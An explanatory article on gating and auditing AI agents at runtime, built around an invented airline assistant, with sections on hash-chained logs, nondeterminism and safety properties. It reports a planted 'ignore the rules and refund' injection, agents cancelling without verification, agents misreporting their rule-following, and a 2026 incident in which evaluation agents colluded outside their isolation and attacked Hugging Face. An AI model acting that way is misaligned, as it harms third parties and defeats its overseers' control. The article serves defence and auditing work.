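# Auditing AI Systems at Runtime and Constraining Their Actions with Rules

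## What an AI application does at runtime and where a rule can act

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot cancel a flight or pay out money on its own. To make such actions possible, a developer places the model in a program that gives it a list of functions and runs one when the model outputs a request for it. A tool call is this structured request, with named arguments. An agent is a model in a program that lets it choose and carry out actions over several steps. Runtime is the period when the program serves real requests, after training and testing.

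The policy of such an application is the set of rules it must follow, whether written in prose or in a formal language. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, found practitioners using the word for privacy law, tone of voice, access rights and the conditions under which a passenger may change a flight for free. Computer scientists have checked running programs against formal rules for decades, a practice called runtime verification since 2001. Agents are harder to check because the component that picks the actions may respond differently to the same request, and because the rules are usually first written in prose.

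### An airline assistant with five rules

Take an invented example, an airline's customer-service assistant. It can look up a booking, change or cancel it, pay a refund and send email. The airline gives it five rules:

- The eligibility rule: cancel only eligible bookings. A booking is eligible if the customer has flown no part of it and at least one of these holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or travel insurance covers the customer's reason.
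- The identity rule: verify the customer's identity before any change.
- The refund cap: refund one customer at most $500 a day.
- The private-data rule: send no private data to an unapproved address.
- The form rule: submit refund requests in a fixed form, with a booking reference, an amount and a reason code.

The eligibility conditions come from the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test suite in which agents serve simulated customers.

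### One request, from message to reply

A customer writes, "Please cancel booking K7R2, I made it this morning." The airline's records show an unused economy ticket, booked three days ago without insurance, for a flight that is still scheduled, so the policy forbids the cancellation.

At the first step, a check has only the customer's words to go on. It can stop an obvious attack, such as text written to make the model disregard its instructions. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guard system for agents, checks user input, and also runs checks when the application registers a tool, when the agent calls one, when a result comes back and when the agent replies. But the customer's words do not determine what the agent will do. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) labelled the call the agent actually proposed rather than the one the request was designed to provoke, because the two can differ.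 A check also cannot tell from the words alone whether the customer's "this morning" is true.

Next the application assembles the model's context from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the tool descriptions and any earlier results. The developer can leave out tools and data at this step. If the refund tool is not listed and the program refuses calls to unlisted tools, the agent cannot pay a refund. Similarly, the model cannot leak a passport number from its context if the application never puts the number there.

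The model then proposes a call, such as `cancel_booking("K7R2")`. According to OpenAI's *function calling* guide, the application receives the call, runs the code itself and sends the output back to the model. Aalto University's course page *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* puts inspection and validation between the request and the execution. This is the best place for a rule, because the proposed action is now concrete but hasn't happened yet.

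A component that allows, refuses or replaces a proposed action before it takes effect is a gate. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define theirs as a function

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}.

It contains a predicate, a test on an action or state that returns true or false. For K7R2, the predicate reads the booking time from the database, calculates that three days have passed, finds no other ground for eligibility and returns false. The customer's story about this morning is not an input, so it doesn't affect the result, however convincing it was.

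If the gate allows the call, the tool runs, and the tool's own code is the last barrier. Some tools check a lot. In the original *τ-bench* test suite (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error, but the agent is responsible for getting the baggage allowance right.

Once the result comes back, a check can inspect what changed, remove private data or planted instructions before the result reaches the model, and raise an alarm. It can no longer prevent the cancellation, so at best someone can reinstate the booking if the seat is still free.

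The reply is the last point where a rule can act. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) puts its guard there, on the grounds that a long task can involve hundreds of tool calls and checking each one would noticeably slow the agent. That is reasonable when the harm is in the text the user receives, but it is too late for K7R2. Delay is also less of a concern with a gate like the one above, which adds only a database read and a comparison, with no model call.

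### The forbidden cancellation that looks like a success

Without the gate, the model acts on the customer's claim and calls the cancellation tool. The tool confirms that K7R2 exists, sets its status to "cancelled" and returns no error. The agent tells the customer that the cancellation is done, and anyone who reads the conversation afterwards sees what looks like polite, efficient service.

Reddy and colleagues call this a silent policy violation, and it accounts for much of the interest in runtime rules. In their airline tests, 78% of a budget model's failures left the database wrong without any tool error. A silent violation requires what they call a policy-permissive tool, which executes any well-formed call, even a forbidden one. A self-enforcing tool would check eligibility itself and return an error for a forbidden call, which the agent could then act on. The airline tools in *τ²-Bench*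 are permissive about cancellation by design, and the policy text includes a warning to the agent that the tool does not check the rules.

Running the agent several times does not solve the problem, because in production it handles each request once and nothing identifies a bad run. Asking the model to review its own work has a similar weakness, because there is no error for it to detect.

The identity rule can also fail unnoticed. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a test in which a simulated customer felt unwell, asked to cancel a reservation and assured the agent that the airline's policy allowed it. An agent under a guard called DynaGuard cancelled at once, without authenticating anyone. The reservation belonged to a different customer. With the same small model, a system that enforces the order of calls refused both the lookup and the cancellation, and the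 agent handed the case to a person. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the method, but it shows that a plausible request and a valid reservation number can be enough to get another customer's reservation cancelled.

### An instruction in the prompt and a check outside the model

The obvious remedy is to tell the model the rules, as *τ²-Bench* does. Its template puts the whole policy in the system prompt and instructs the agent to always follow it. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) still supplies its airline policy this way, and that policy includes a warning that the tools do not check the rules.

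Baracaldo calls relying on instructions to the model "Pretty Please" enforcement. The model receives an instruction as text, alongside the customer's text, and the instruction influences what the model writes next. The program does not halt when the model fails to follow it. In her example, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

Putting a policy in an agent's prompt prevented most violations in tests by Shang and colleagues. They designed requests to provoke violations of ten kinds of rule, such as spending limits and access to other people's records, and gave them to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent carried out a forbidden call in over 98% of these episodes. With the policy, it did so in between 13% and 15%, but it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. An airline would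 presumably see a lower rate of violations, because ordinary customers are not trying to provoke them. Still, if roughly one determined attempt in seven succeeds, customers will discover that the agent can be made to break the rules.

The instruction should stay because it helps the agent avoid proposing actions that would be blocked, and Baracaldo does not object to using it that way. But it cannot guarantee compliance, and for some rules the model lacks the necessary facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that the model has to apply prompted rules without seeing the database fields they depend on. For example, the airline's assistant may have an instruction not to write to unapproved addresses but no information about which addresses those are.

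A check outside the model can have access to those fields. Such a check can be deterministic or a judge. A deterministic check always gives the same verdict for the same inputs and recorded state, but it doesn't make the model or the whole application deterministic, so the agent may still propose different actions on different runs. A judge is a model that decides, with some error rate, whether an action or output breaks a rule. Shang and colleagues trained a judge that is separate from the agent. On scenarios similar to its training data, it let a forbidden call through in 8.2% of the provoking episodes and blocked something in 7.5% of the harmless ones. A violation that a check lets through is a miss, and a permitted action that it refuses is a false block.

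Baracaldo recommends deterministic enforcement wherever the rule is concrete enough, and accepts statistical enforcement for vague rules such as "do not flatter the user", for which nothing firmer exists. That seems right, but deterministic checks also miss violations and block permitted actions when the programmer has encoded the rule wrongly, and they repeat the mistake every time. Counting only misses is a poor way to choose between checks, because a check that blocks everything has no misses. The safe success rate, the share of all tasks completed correctly and without breaking a rule, penalises both kinds of error.

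### Auditing and enforcement

A trace is the ordered record of an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and outputs in one run. Auditing means recording and judging traces, while enforcement means intervening in the run. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) divides this work by when it happens: checks before execution determine whether a call proceeds, monitors during execution track state and the flow of information, and checks after execution support debugging, auditing and recovery.

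The same predicate can block an action before it runs or detect it afterward. At the gate, the eligibility test stops the cancellation of K7R2. Run overnight on the day's traces, it finds the cancellation after the fact, and an employee has to phone the customer. The guard from Shang and colleagues combines both uses. It returns one of five levels (pass, monitor, verify, modify, block), but in their main evaluation only "block" stops the call, and the lower levels are just notes for someone to read. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes an intermediate approach, in which the check returns the call with an explanation and the agent can try again up to a set limit, after which the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

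A gate must decide using only what the application knows before the call, while an auditor has more time and more information, including everything that happened afterward. A gate suits a rule whose every violation shows at a definite point in the trace, which computer scientists call a safety property.

An audit that checks only the final outcome can miss rule violations. Yao and colleagues score an agent mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one, and they acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it skipped a confirmation that the policy requires. The same comparison would miss a violation of the identity rule if the assistant canceled an eligible booking for its real owner without verifying who was asking, because the final database would still be correct.

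### The model proposes, the rules decide

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen ways of coupling a language model with executable rules. The gate for K7R2 already follows the fourth, "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The model proposes one action, and the rules admit it, refuse it with a reason or narrow the choice. A host program executes only what the rules admit, and a person approves whatever the rules reserve for people. The model receives the reason for each refusal so that it can plan again, and a step limit ends a run if its actions keep being refused.

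Their demonstration is a university admissions assistant that may look up entry requirements and answer an applicant. It could also propose to send an offer of admission, but the rules would refuse because its task does not grant that action. The rules also treat a model's statement that it has finished as a proposal, and accept it only on recorded evidence. In the airline's case, the application would send "your booking is cancelled" only if the database showed the cancellation.

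Security engineers have long built systems this way. In the standard division Baracaldo describes, an enforcement point intercepts the action, a decision point decides whether to allow it, and a separate store holds the policies. The airline can then lower its refund cap without changing the assistant. This assumes that every route to the booking database passes through the enforcement point.

The evidence for the pattern itself is thin. Handschuh and colleagues report one demonstration run and state that no measurement yet isolates its effect. By design, the rules also only limit which actions are possible, and don't ensure that a permitted action is a good one. If the customer has two eligible bookings and the agent cancels the wrong one, the eligibility gate will allow it.

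### What each of the five rules needs

| Rule | What the check must read | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | The proposed call and the booking record | Deterministic gate on a single action |
| Identity | Earlier events in the same trace, and who owns the booking | Deterministic gate with a memory of the run |
| Refund cap | All refunds to this customer today | Deterministic gate with a running total |
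| Private data | The recipient, the content and where the content came from | Deterministic check of the address and of data from marked sources; a judge for free text |
| Form | The text of the refund request | Deterministic format check, or a constraint while the model writes |

The table makes the eligibility rule look slightly easier to check than it is. A database can show that the customer holds insurance, but it takes judgement to decide whether "my mother is in hospital" is a covered reason, and a document to verify that it is true. The developer can keep the gate deterministic by having a person or a judge assess the reason first and record the result in a field that the gate reads.

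The refund cap requires the broadest context of the five, although it looks the simplest. A $300 refund in the morning and a $250 refund in the afternoon are each under the limit but together exceed it, and they may occur in separate conversations with separate traces. In that case, a gate that reads only the current conversation would admit both.

The risk with the form rule is expecting too much from it. A refund request for $5,000 can have every field in its proper place and still be one that should not be approved.

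## Recording behaviour and auditing the record

An auditor can apply a rule only to what the application recorded. The airline's stored conversations alone would not show that cancelling K7R2 was forbidden, because the booking date was in the database and never appeared in the chat.

### What one record has to hold

The application should write a record for every action the agent proposes, including the ones the gate refuses. The program should write it and not the model, since a model's account of its own conduct is just more generated text. Here is a record of the refused cancellation, with invented values:

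```
record            88213
time              2026-10-06 14:02:11 UTC
run and step      run 5521, step 4
acting for        customer C-1907, verified at step 2 by emailed code
agent             airline-assistant, version 3.2
model             requested: model-x; responding: model-x-2026-09-15
instructions      system prompt, version 41
rule              eligibility rule, version 14
proposed call     cancel_booking("K7R2")
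input sources     "K7R2": customer's message, step 1
state read        bookings database at 14:02:11: booked 2026-10-03 09:40,
                  economy, unused, no insurance, flight still scheduled
verdict           refuse
reason            no ground for eligibility holds
approval          none requested
executed call     none
previous hash     9f2c...
hash              41ab...
```

If the gate had allowed the call, the application would add a second record when the tool returned. A permitted call without a matching result points to a crash partway through.

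Some of these fields matter mainly when somebody disputes a decision. The record includes the rule version because rules change. If the airline lowers its refund cap to $300 in November, an auditor who finds a $400 refund from October needs October's rule to judge it. The record lists the model twice, once as requested and once as used, because a provider may answer a request for a general model name with a particular dated release, and the next release may behave differently.

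The state matters because databases change. The customer might upgrade K7R2 to business class next week, and an auditor who then looked up the booking would conclude that the gate had refused an eligible cancellation. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had to discard a whole run over a fault of this kind in *LiveMACE*, a test in which models traded in live markets with pretend money. The agent bought something, checked its account, saw its old holdings because the display lagged behind the trades, and repeated the purchase several times. An auditor who saw only the purchases would blame the agent, but a record of what the agent saw before each one would point to the platform.

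The source of each input matters most for the private-data rule. An email address from the customer's verified profile and the same address from a web page the agent read are identical strings, and benchmark traces often don't distinguish them. Recording both the proposed and the executed call is useful because a gate may replace one call with another, and a log of only executed calls would hide a customer's repeated attempts to talk the agent into forbidden ones.

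The record of an approval should include what the approver saw. If an employee clicked "yes" under "Cancel K7R2?" without seeing the booking date, they have not approved an exception to the eligibility rule.

### Hash chains

Whoever can edit the log can also edit the evidence. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It relies on a cryptographic hash function H, which turns a record of any length into a short string. Changing one digit of the record gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records that share one. The chain works as follows:

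1. The application writes the first record, r₁, and stores its hash, h₁ = H(r₁).
2. It joins h₁ to the text of the second record and hashes the two together: h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂), where ‖ means "joined to".
3. It continues in the same way, so that hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ) and each hash depends on every record before it.
4. Every hour, say, it sends the latest hash to somebody outside the airline.
5. An auditor later recomputes the chain from the records and compares the result with the outside copy.

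Suppose an employee changes record 88213 so that the customer appears to have booked that morning. This changes the record's hash and every later one, so the final hash no longer matches the one that the outsider holds. Without step 4, which people are tempted to skip, the chain proves very little against the airline itself, because anyone who controls the log can alter a record and recompute all the later hashes in seconds, leaving the chain internally consistent. Even with step 4, records written since the last outside copy are not protected from this.

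A match proves that the records up to that point, and their order, haven't changed since the application sent the hash. It doesn't prove that the records are accurate, because false entries can be hashed too.

The chain also cannot reveal an event that the application never logged. If an employee cancels K7R2 directly in the database, or the agent finds a route around the gate, the application writes no record and the chain has no gap. To find such events, the airline needs a second source. It could list each night's cancellations from the booking database and check that each one has a matching record. Better, the database could reject any cancellation that arrives without a record number. Unlogged reads are harder to detect than unlogged changes, because looking at a passport number leaves no change in the database to compare with the log.

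### Shared formats and the privacy cost of a full log

Companies can take some of these fields from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report their operations and has conventions for AI agents. A span is a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool, along with fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the requested model and the responding model. A companion page, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, covers individual calls to a model.

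These fields mostly describe how the model operates, which is what an engineer needs to know when the service is slow or expensive. The airline would have to add fields for the rule version, the state that the gate read and the approval. It should also record which version of the conventions it used, because they are still changing. Both pages have the status "Development", and the project no longer maintains the old page and directs readers to a new repository. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, still describes the new repository's contents as under development and recommends paying attention to versions when adopting them.

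Under the conventions, a program reports the chat history and system prompt only if the developer switches this on. An airline that uses the standard instrumentation with its default settings may therefore learn how many tokens a conversation used but not what the customer asked for. An older edition, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any tool that captures prompts to include a way to turn capture off, and listed data privacy as the first reason.

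Logging everything creates a privacy risk. The airline's log would soon contain passport numbers, home addresses and customers' medical reasons for cancelling, possibly in a system open to more employees than the booking database is. If an outside company hosts the log, writing to it transfers private data, so the private-data rule should apply.

The airline can reduce this by logging only the fields that a predicate reads. Auditing the eligibility rule requires five facts about a booking, and none of them is medical if somebody has already assessed the insurance reason. Auditing free text for leaks requires the text itself, but the airline can keep the messages in a separate store with few readers and an early deletion date, and put only their hashes in the chain. Auditors can still verify the chain after the text is deleted. The application should mix a long random value into each hash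 and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise, anyone could recover a passport number by hashing every possible number until one matched.

### Why running the model again may not reproduce the run

Auditors could store only the inputs and rerun the model when a question came up, if rerunning it reproduced the original output. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output.

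In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. In an experiment reported in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers asked a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first diverged at the 103rd, where 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

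A model can produce different text from the same input because of rounding and the number of requests a server is handling. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums and therefore the order in which it adds, which shifts the token probabilities slightly. The text usually stays the same, but if two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can reverse their ranking, and the text differs from that point on.

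The unpredictable element in ordinary model serving is other people's traffic. This matters to an auditor because the airline can't recreate the traffic that was on the server at 14:02. Many engineers blame a simpler cause, parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this explanation fails for ordinary model serving, since repeating one matrix multiplication on the same chip a thousand times gives exactly the same result.

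Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the program's sequence of random choices, doesn't remove the effect of the batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the sampling, but only a change to the serving software removes the batch effect. OpenTelemetry accordingly describes its seed field as making the same result "more likely".

The size of the effect depends on the token's probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several chips, models and batch sizes, and found negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1 and substantial variation between 0.2 and 0.8. This is a problem for audits because the step in dispute is probably one where the agent was close to undecided, such as between cancelling a booking and asking another question, and a rerun is least likely to repeat that step.

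Engineers can remove the batch effect, but doing so slows generation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations concerned so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition, and all thousand answers came out identical. On a smaller model, a set of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports the improved version's slowdown as a throughput loss of about 61.5%, but that figure is the increase in time, and throughput fell by about 38%. The paper also describes a later project, LLM-42, which generates text in the normal fast way, verifies it and rolls back where the check fails. The
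 slowdown depends on how much of the traffic needs to be reproducible, so an airline with its own servers could use LLM-42 for refunds and cancellations alone.

Most airlines rent their models, though, and can't choose how the provider serves them. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, adds that some current frontier models don't accept a temperature setting. His solution comes from older debugging tools, which record every unpredictable input to a program so that the rest can be rerun exactly. The model's output counts as one of those inputs, so the application stores it along with everything the model received (system prompt, tool descriptions and the full message history) and each result a tool returned. The application should also store clock readings, since the eligibility rule compares times.

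With this material the airline can replay a run without calling the model. For example, if a programmer fixes a mistake in the eligibility predicate, she can run last month's proposals and recorded states through the corrected version and list the verdicts that change. The replay must use the recorded tool results, because calling the real tools would pay the refunds a second time.

Whether the agent would do the same thing again is a separate question, and the answer is a frequency. Shah reports an action-match rate, the share of replayed decisions that match the original. To measure only the model's contribution, the agent's environment must stay fixed. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore uses ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. It leaves the temperature at 1.0, the default for most providers, to observe agents as companies deploy them.

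### Finding the step that caused the violation

The record shows which call broke the rule, but the mistake often occurred earlier. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The mistake is in the decision, which the refund call only carries out. Models are bad at reading a transcript and identifying the step where the mistake occurred. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best accuracy is about 14%.

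Shah instead proposes an experiment that keeps everything before step k as it happened, has the model decide step k afresh, continues the run to its end, and repeats this many times. If the bad outcome becomes much rarer, step k made a difference. But redoing an early step also redoes every later one, so a harmless greeting at step 1 can look like a cause. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain, since later decisions came too late to prevent the bad outcome.

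This stops working when a failure requires two mistakes. Suppose the assistant pays a forbidden refund only if it misreads the fare and overlooks an earlier refund, and that it makes each mistake with probability 0.3 when it decides afresh. A new run then fails with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, compared with 1 for the run that did fail, so the two steps together account for a difference of 0.91. Redoing one step while the other stays wrong lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Adding the separate effects of the two steps gives 1.4, which is more than their combined effect of 0.91.

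The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages a step's effect over the possible orders of fixing the steps. Fixing a step first removes 0.7, and fixing it second removes 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21. Each step therefore receives (0.7 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.455, and the two shares add up to 0.91. In an artificial case with this structure, Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about zero for a third step that had no influence.

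So far, the program has recovered causes that Shah planted in small artificial systems. That is the right first test, but it gives little evidence of how the program would handle a forty-step conversation with a real customer. The program also takes a lot of computation because every step needs many new runs, so an airline would reserve it for serious incidents.

### Scripts, model auditors and human samples

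A script can check the records against four of the airline's rules at almost no cost, so the airline can run it on every record every night. The private-data rule also needs a model auditor to check free text.

*LiveMACE* applied both methods to the same decisions. Over 30 days in April and May 2026, five models traded under hard limits, such as a cap of 15% on any single asset, and softer preferences. A program checked each decision against the rules. A model auditor read the reasoning behind each decision and scored whether the trading model had identified the applicable rules and properly resolved conflicts between them. Zhao and colleagues call this score the auditability score.

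DeepSeek-V3.2 had a hard-rule pass rate of 0.877, almost as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.888, but its auditability score was much lower, at 0.623 against 0.882. Many of its compliant decisions included little explicit checking, and some relied on wrong figures for its own portfolio. Profit did not predict compliance. GPT-5.4 earned nearly the same return as DeepSeek-V3.2, about 5.7%, but its hard-rule pass rate was only 0.682.

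The most common hard violation was exceeding the 15% cap, usually because the agents had added up their existing holdings, the new order and the price changes incorrectly, not because they had ignored the cap. Agents could easily make the same mistake with the airline's refund cap. A script that does the addition will catch it, even when the agent's explanation sounds confident.

To find out how far the auditability scores depended on the auditor, Zhao and colleagues gave the same traces and instructions to three different models:

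| Audited agent | Qwen3.5 as auditor | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as auditor | GPT-5.5 as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.882 | 0.782 | 0.645 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.775 | 0.699 | 0.652 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.677 | 0.744 | 0.586 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.623 | 0.680 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.511 | 0.545 | 0.428 |

The average rank correlation between pairs of auditors was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only five agents, that figure is coarse, but all three auditors put the same two agents at the bottom. The auditors agreed much less on absolute scores. If a company set the pass mark at 0.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro would pass with two of the auditors and fail with the third. A model auditor therefore seems more useful for comparing two versions of an agent than for certifying one. A company that changes its auditor should rescore the old traces before it reports a trend.

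Agreement also varied with the question. In another part of the study, two auditors scored how the agents used their tools. Their scores were within 0.1 of each other 95.6% of the time on whether an agent had gathered enough information, but only 69.4% of the time on whether it had done so efficiently.

None of this shows that the auditors were right, since they can share a mistake and all of them also received the output of the rule-checking program. To estimate how often they err, people must read a random sample of traces, including some that the auditor passed. Suppose the airline's assistant has 10,000 conversations in a month and the model auditor flags 200 of them. Employees read all 200 and confirm 140 violations. They now know that 60 flags were false alarms, but not how many violations the auditor missed. So they also read 500 of the 9,800 unflagged conversations, chosen at random,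 and find 2 violations. Scaled up to all 9,800, that suggests the auditor missed about 39 violations and caught 140 of about 179, or 78%.

The 78% catch rate is an imprecise estimate. With 2 cases in 500, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of misses runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%. That corresponds to between 5 and 141 misses, and a catch rate between 50% and 97%. Violations are rare in an application that works reasonably well, so a small sample can't measure misses precisely. The airline can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily where violations are more likely, such as in conversations that ended with an email to a new address, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

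### What the agent reports about itself

An agent's own report of which rules it followed is easy to collect, but people can easily trust it too much. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that manages the stored instructions a coding agent carries from one session to the next, and keeps the agent's reports separate from independent findings. The agent cites the instructions it is applying as it works. Afterwards, a separate branch of the conversation reviews the whole exchange and gives each instruction a verdict: violated, shaped the result, not applicable, or no visible effect. The interface marks a verdict as "self-reported" if it comes from the agent's citations and "audit-found" if it comes from the review.

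The worked example shows why the label is useful. A developer has stored the rule that prices are whole numbers of cents. The agent charges a test order of $12.50 and enters the amount as 12.5, where the rule requires 1250. The agent doesn't mention the rule, so its citations wouldn't reveal the violation, but the review finds it and identifies where it occurred. Even when the agent does cite a rule, the citation is evidence of little more than the rule's presence in its context. In an earlier step, the agent cites the rule that it must recompute order totals on the server while announcing that it is reading the total from the customer's request, which the rule forbids.

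Zhang and colleagues run the review in the same agent software, on a branch that shares the main conversation's context. This saves money and gives the reviewer all the background, but the reviewer also sees any planted instruction that misled the agent and may be misled by it too. For the airline, a different model that reads only the record would be safer, and a script, rather than either model, should check the cents rule.

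### Why a log may not settle the purpose of an action

Some rules depend on why somebody did something. Hospital staff in the United States may open a patient's record for treatment or billing but not out of curiosity, and an airline might allow its assistant to read a customer's travel history only to handle that customer's request. Because the same action can be done for different reasons, an auditor sometimes can't tell from a log of actions whether the purpose was allowed.

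*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) examines what an auditor can conclude about the purpose of a person's actions. It defines an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. The auditor models the situation using the possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for how well an action in a given state serves the purpose. A plan is optimal if it maximises the expected total reward and contains no step that the person could have dropped without reducing that reward.

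The auditor then compares the log with all the optimal plans for the permitted purposes. If none fits, the action broke the rule. If one fits, the auditor learns only that the action may have had a permitted purpose. In the paper's example, a physician sends a patient's file to his own private practice, which specialises in analysing X-rays. If he sent it before anyone had taken an X-ray, the practice had nothing to analyse, so treatment can't have been the purpose. If he sent it afterwards, he may have wanted a diagnosis or the fee, and the auditor can't tell which from the log alone.

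The method assumes that the person under audit plans sensibly, which is doubtful for language models. In *LiveMACE*, the auditors gave all four tested models their lowest tool-use marks for efficiency, because the agents made redundant calls. If the airline's assistant opens a travel history it doesn't need, it has broken a rule that permits access only for the customer's request. But the lookup alone doesn't show that the assistant had some other aim, because agents often make pointless lookups.

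One way to avoid this guessing is to require agents to justify their actions in advance. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025), a framework for organisations such as hospitals that share sensitive data, requires an agent to support each action with statements and agreements that prove it is permitted. The proof follows fixed logical rules, so any auditor who checks it gets the same answer. Esterhuyse and colleagues also show that once an action counts as permitted, no later statement or change to the agreements can undo that result. In the airline's case, the agent would justify a permitted cancellation with the eligibility rule and a statement from the booking system that the ticket is business class. This would show that the cancellation was permitted, which is usually what the airline needs to know, but not why the agent made it. The proof would still succeed if the booking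 system's statement were false.

### What outsiders could establish about the Hugging Face incident

A case from 2026 shows how much records can establish and what their limits are. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. It also reported that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

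Those findings describe who did what and with whom, and an outsider with the records can check them by counting. METR was more careful about motive, writing that the attack seemed primarily motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and not by stealing the answers. An investigator of AI agents has an advantage over the hospital auditor here, because agents often write out their reasoning before they act. But that reasoning is also generated text, so it can support a conclusion about motive but not prove it.

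According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack took place from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had likely carried it out. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on July 16. Good records shorten an investigation, but someone has to review them routinely to catch an attack before the victim reports it. An outside investigator also normally depends on the operator to hand over the complete log. The hashes described earlier help the investigator check that the log is complete only if the operator stored them elsewhere before the incident.

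### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to build in the means to record events automatically throughout the system's lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has been substantially modified, and to monitor the system after its sale. They must also let the organisation that uses the system oversee its operation.

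The article leaves the log's design largely open. It doesn't mention hash chains, rule versions or replay. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Separate articles require providers and users to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

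An amending law has moved the Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Much of the published guidance still gives the old date. The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, including hiring and credit, and the 2028 date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. An assistant that cancels flights and pays refunds probably falls into neither group, so the airline will keep records for its own disputes with customers, within the time limits set by privacy law.

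## Which rules a check can enforce before an action happens

The gate for K7R2 can work because a forbidden cancellation breaks the eligibility rule at a definite moment. Other rules have no such moment. Suppose the airline also had a rule that its assistant must eventually confirm every refund by email. An assistant that has paid a refund but sent no email has not broken this rule, however long it has waited, because it could still send one. No single action violates the rule, so a gate cannot enforce it by blocking an action.

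### Bad prefixes

A prefix of a trace is everything up to some step. It is bad for a rule if no continuation could make the whole trace comply. Once the assistant has cancelled K7R2 against the policy, nothing it does later changes the fact that it made a forbidden cancellation. A safety property is a rule for which every violating trace has a bad prefix. In symbols, let P be the set of infinite traces that obey the rule, and let x[1..n] be the first n actions of a trace x. P is a safety property if

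for every x ∉ P there is an n such that, for every continuation y, x[1..n] followed by y ∉ P.

The traces are infinite because the theory makes no assumption about when the application stops.

A liveness property is one that any finite trace can be extended to satisfy. The confirmation rule is an example. A theorem from the 1980s shows that any rule about individual traces splits into a safety part and a liveness part. In the rule "Verify the customer before any change, and confirm the change afterwards", verification is the safety part, which a gate can enforce, and confirmation is the liveness part, which needs another mechanism.

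### Monitors that halt a program and monitors that hold actions back

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. It shows that they can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has information only about the steps taken so far. To stop a forbidden trace, it has to halt the program after some finite number of steps, which also rules out every other continuation of those steps. This avoids blocking compliant traces only if the steps form a bad prefix, meaning that no continuation of them would comply.

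His simplest example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor permits everything in its "no file read" state and moves to its "file read" state when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send a message.

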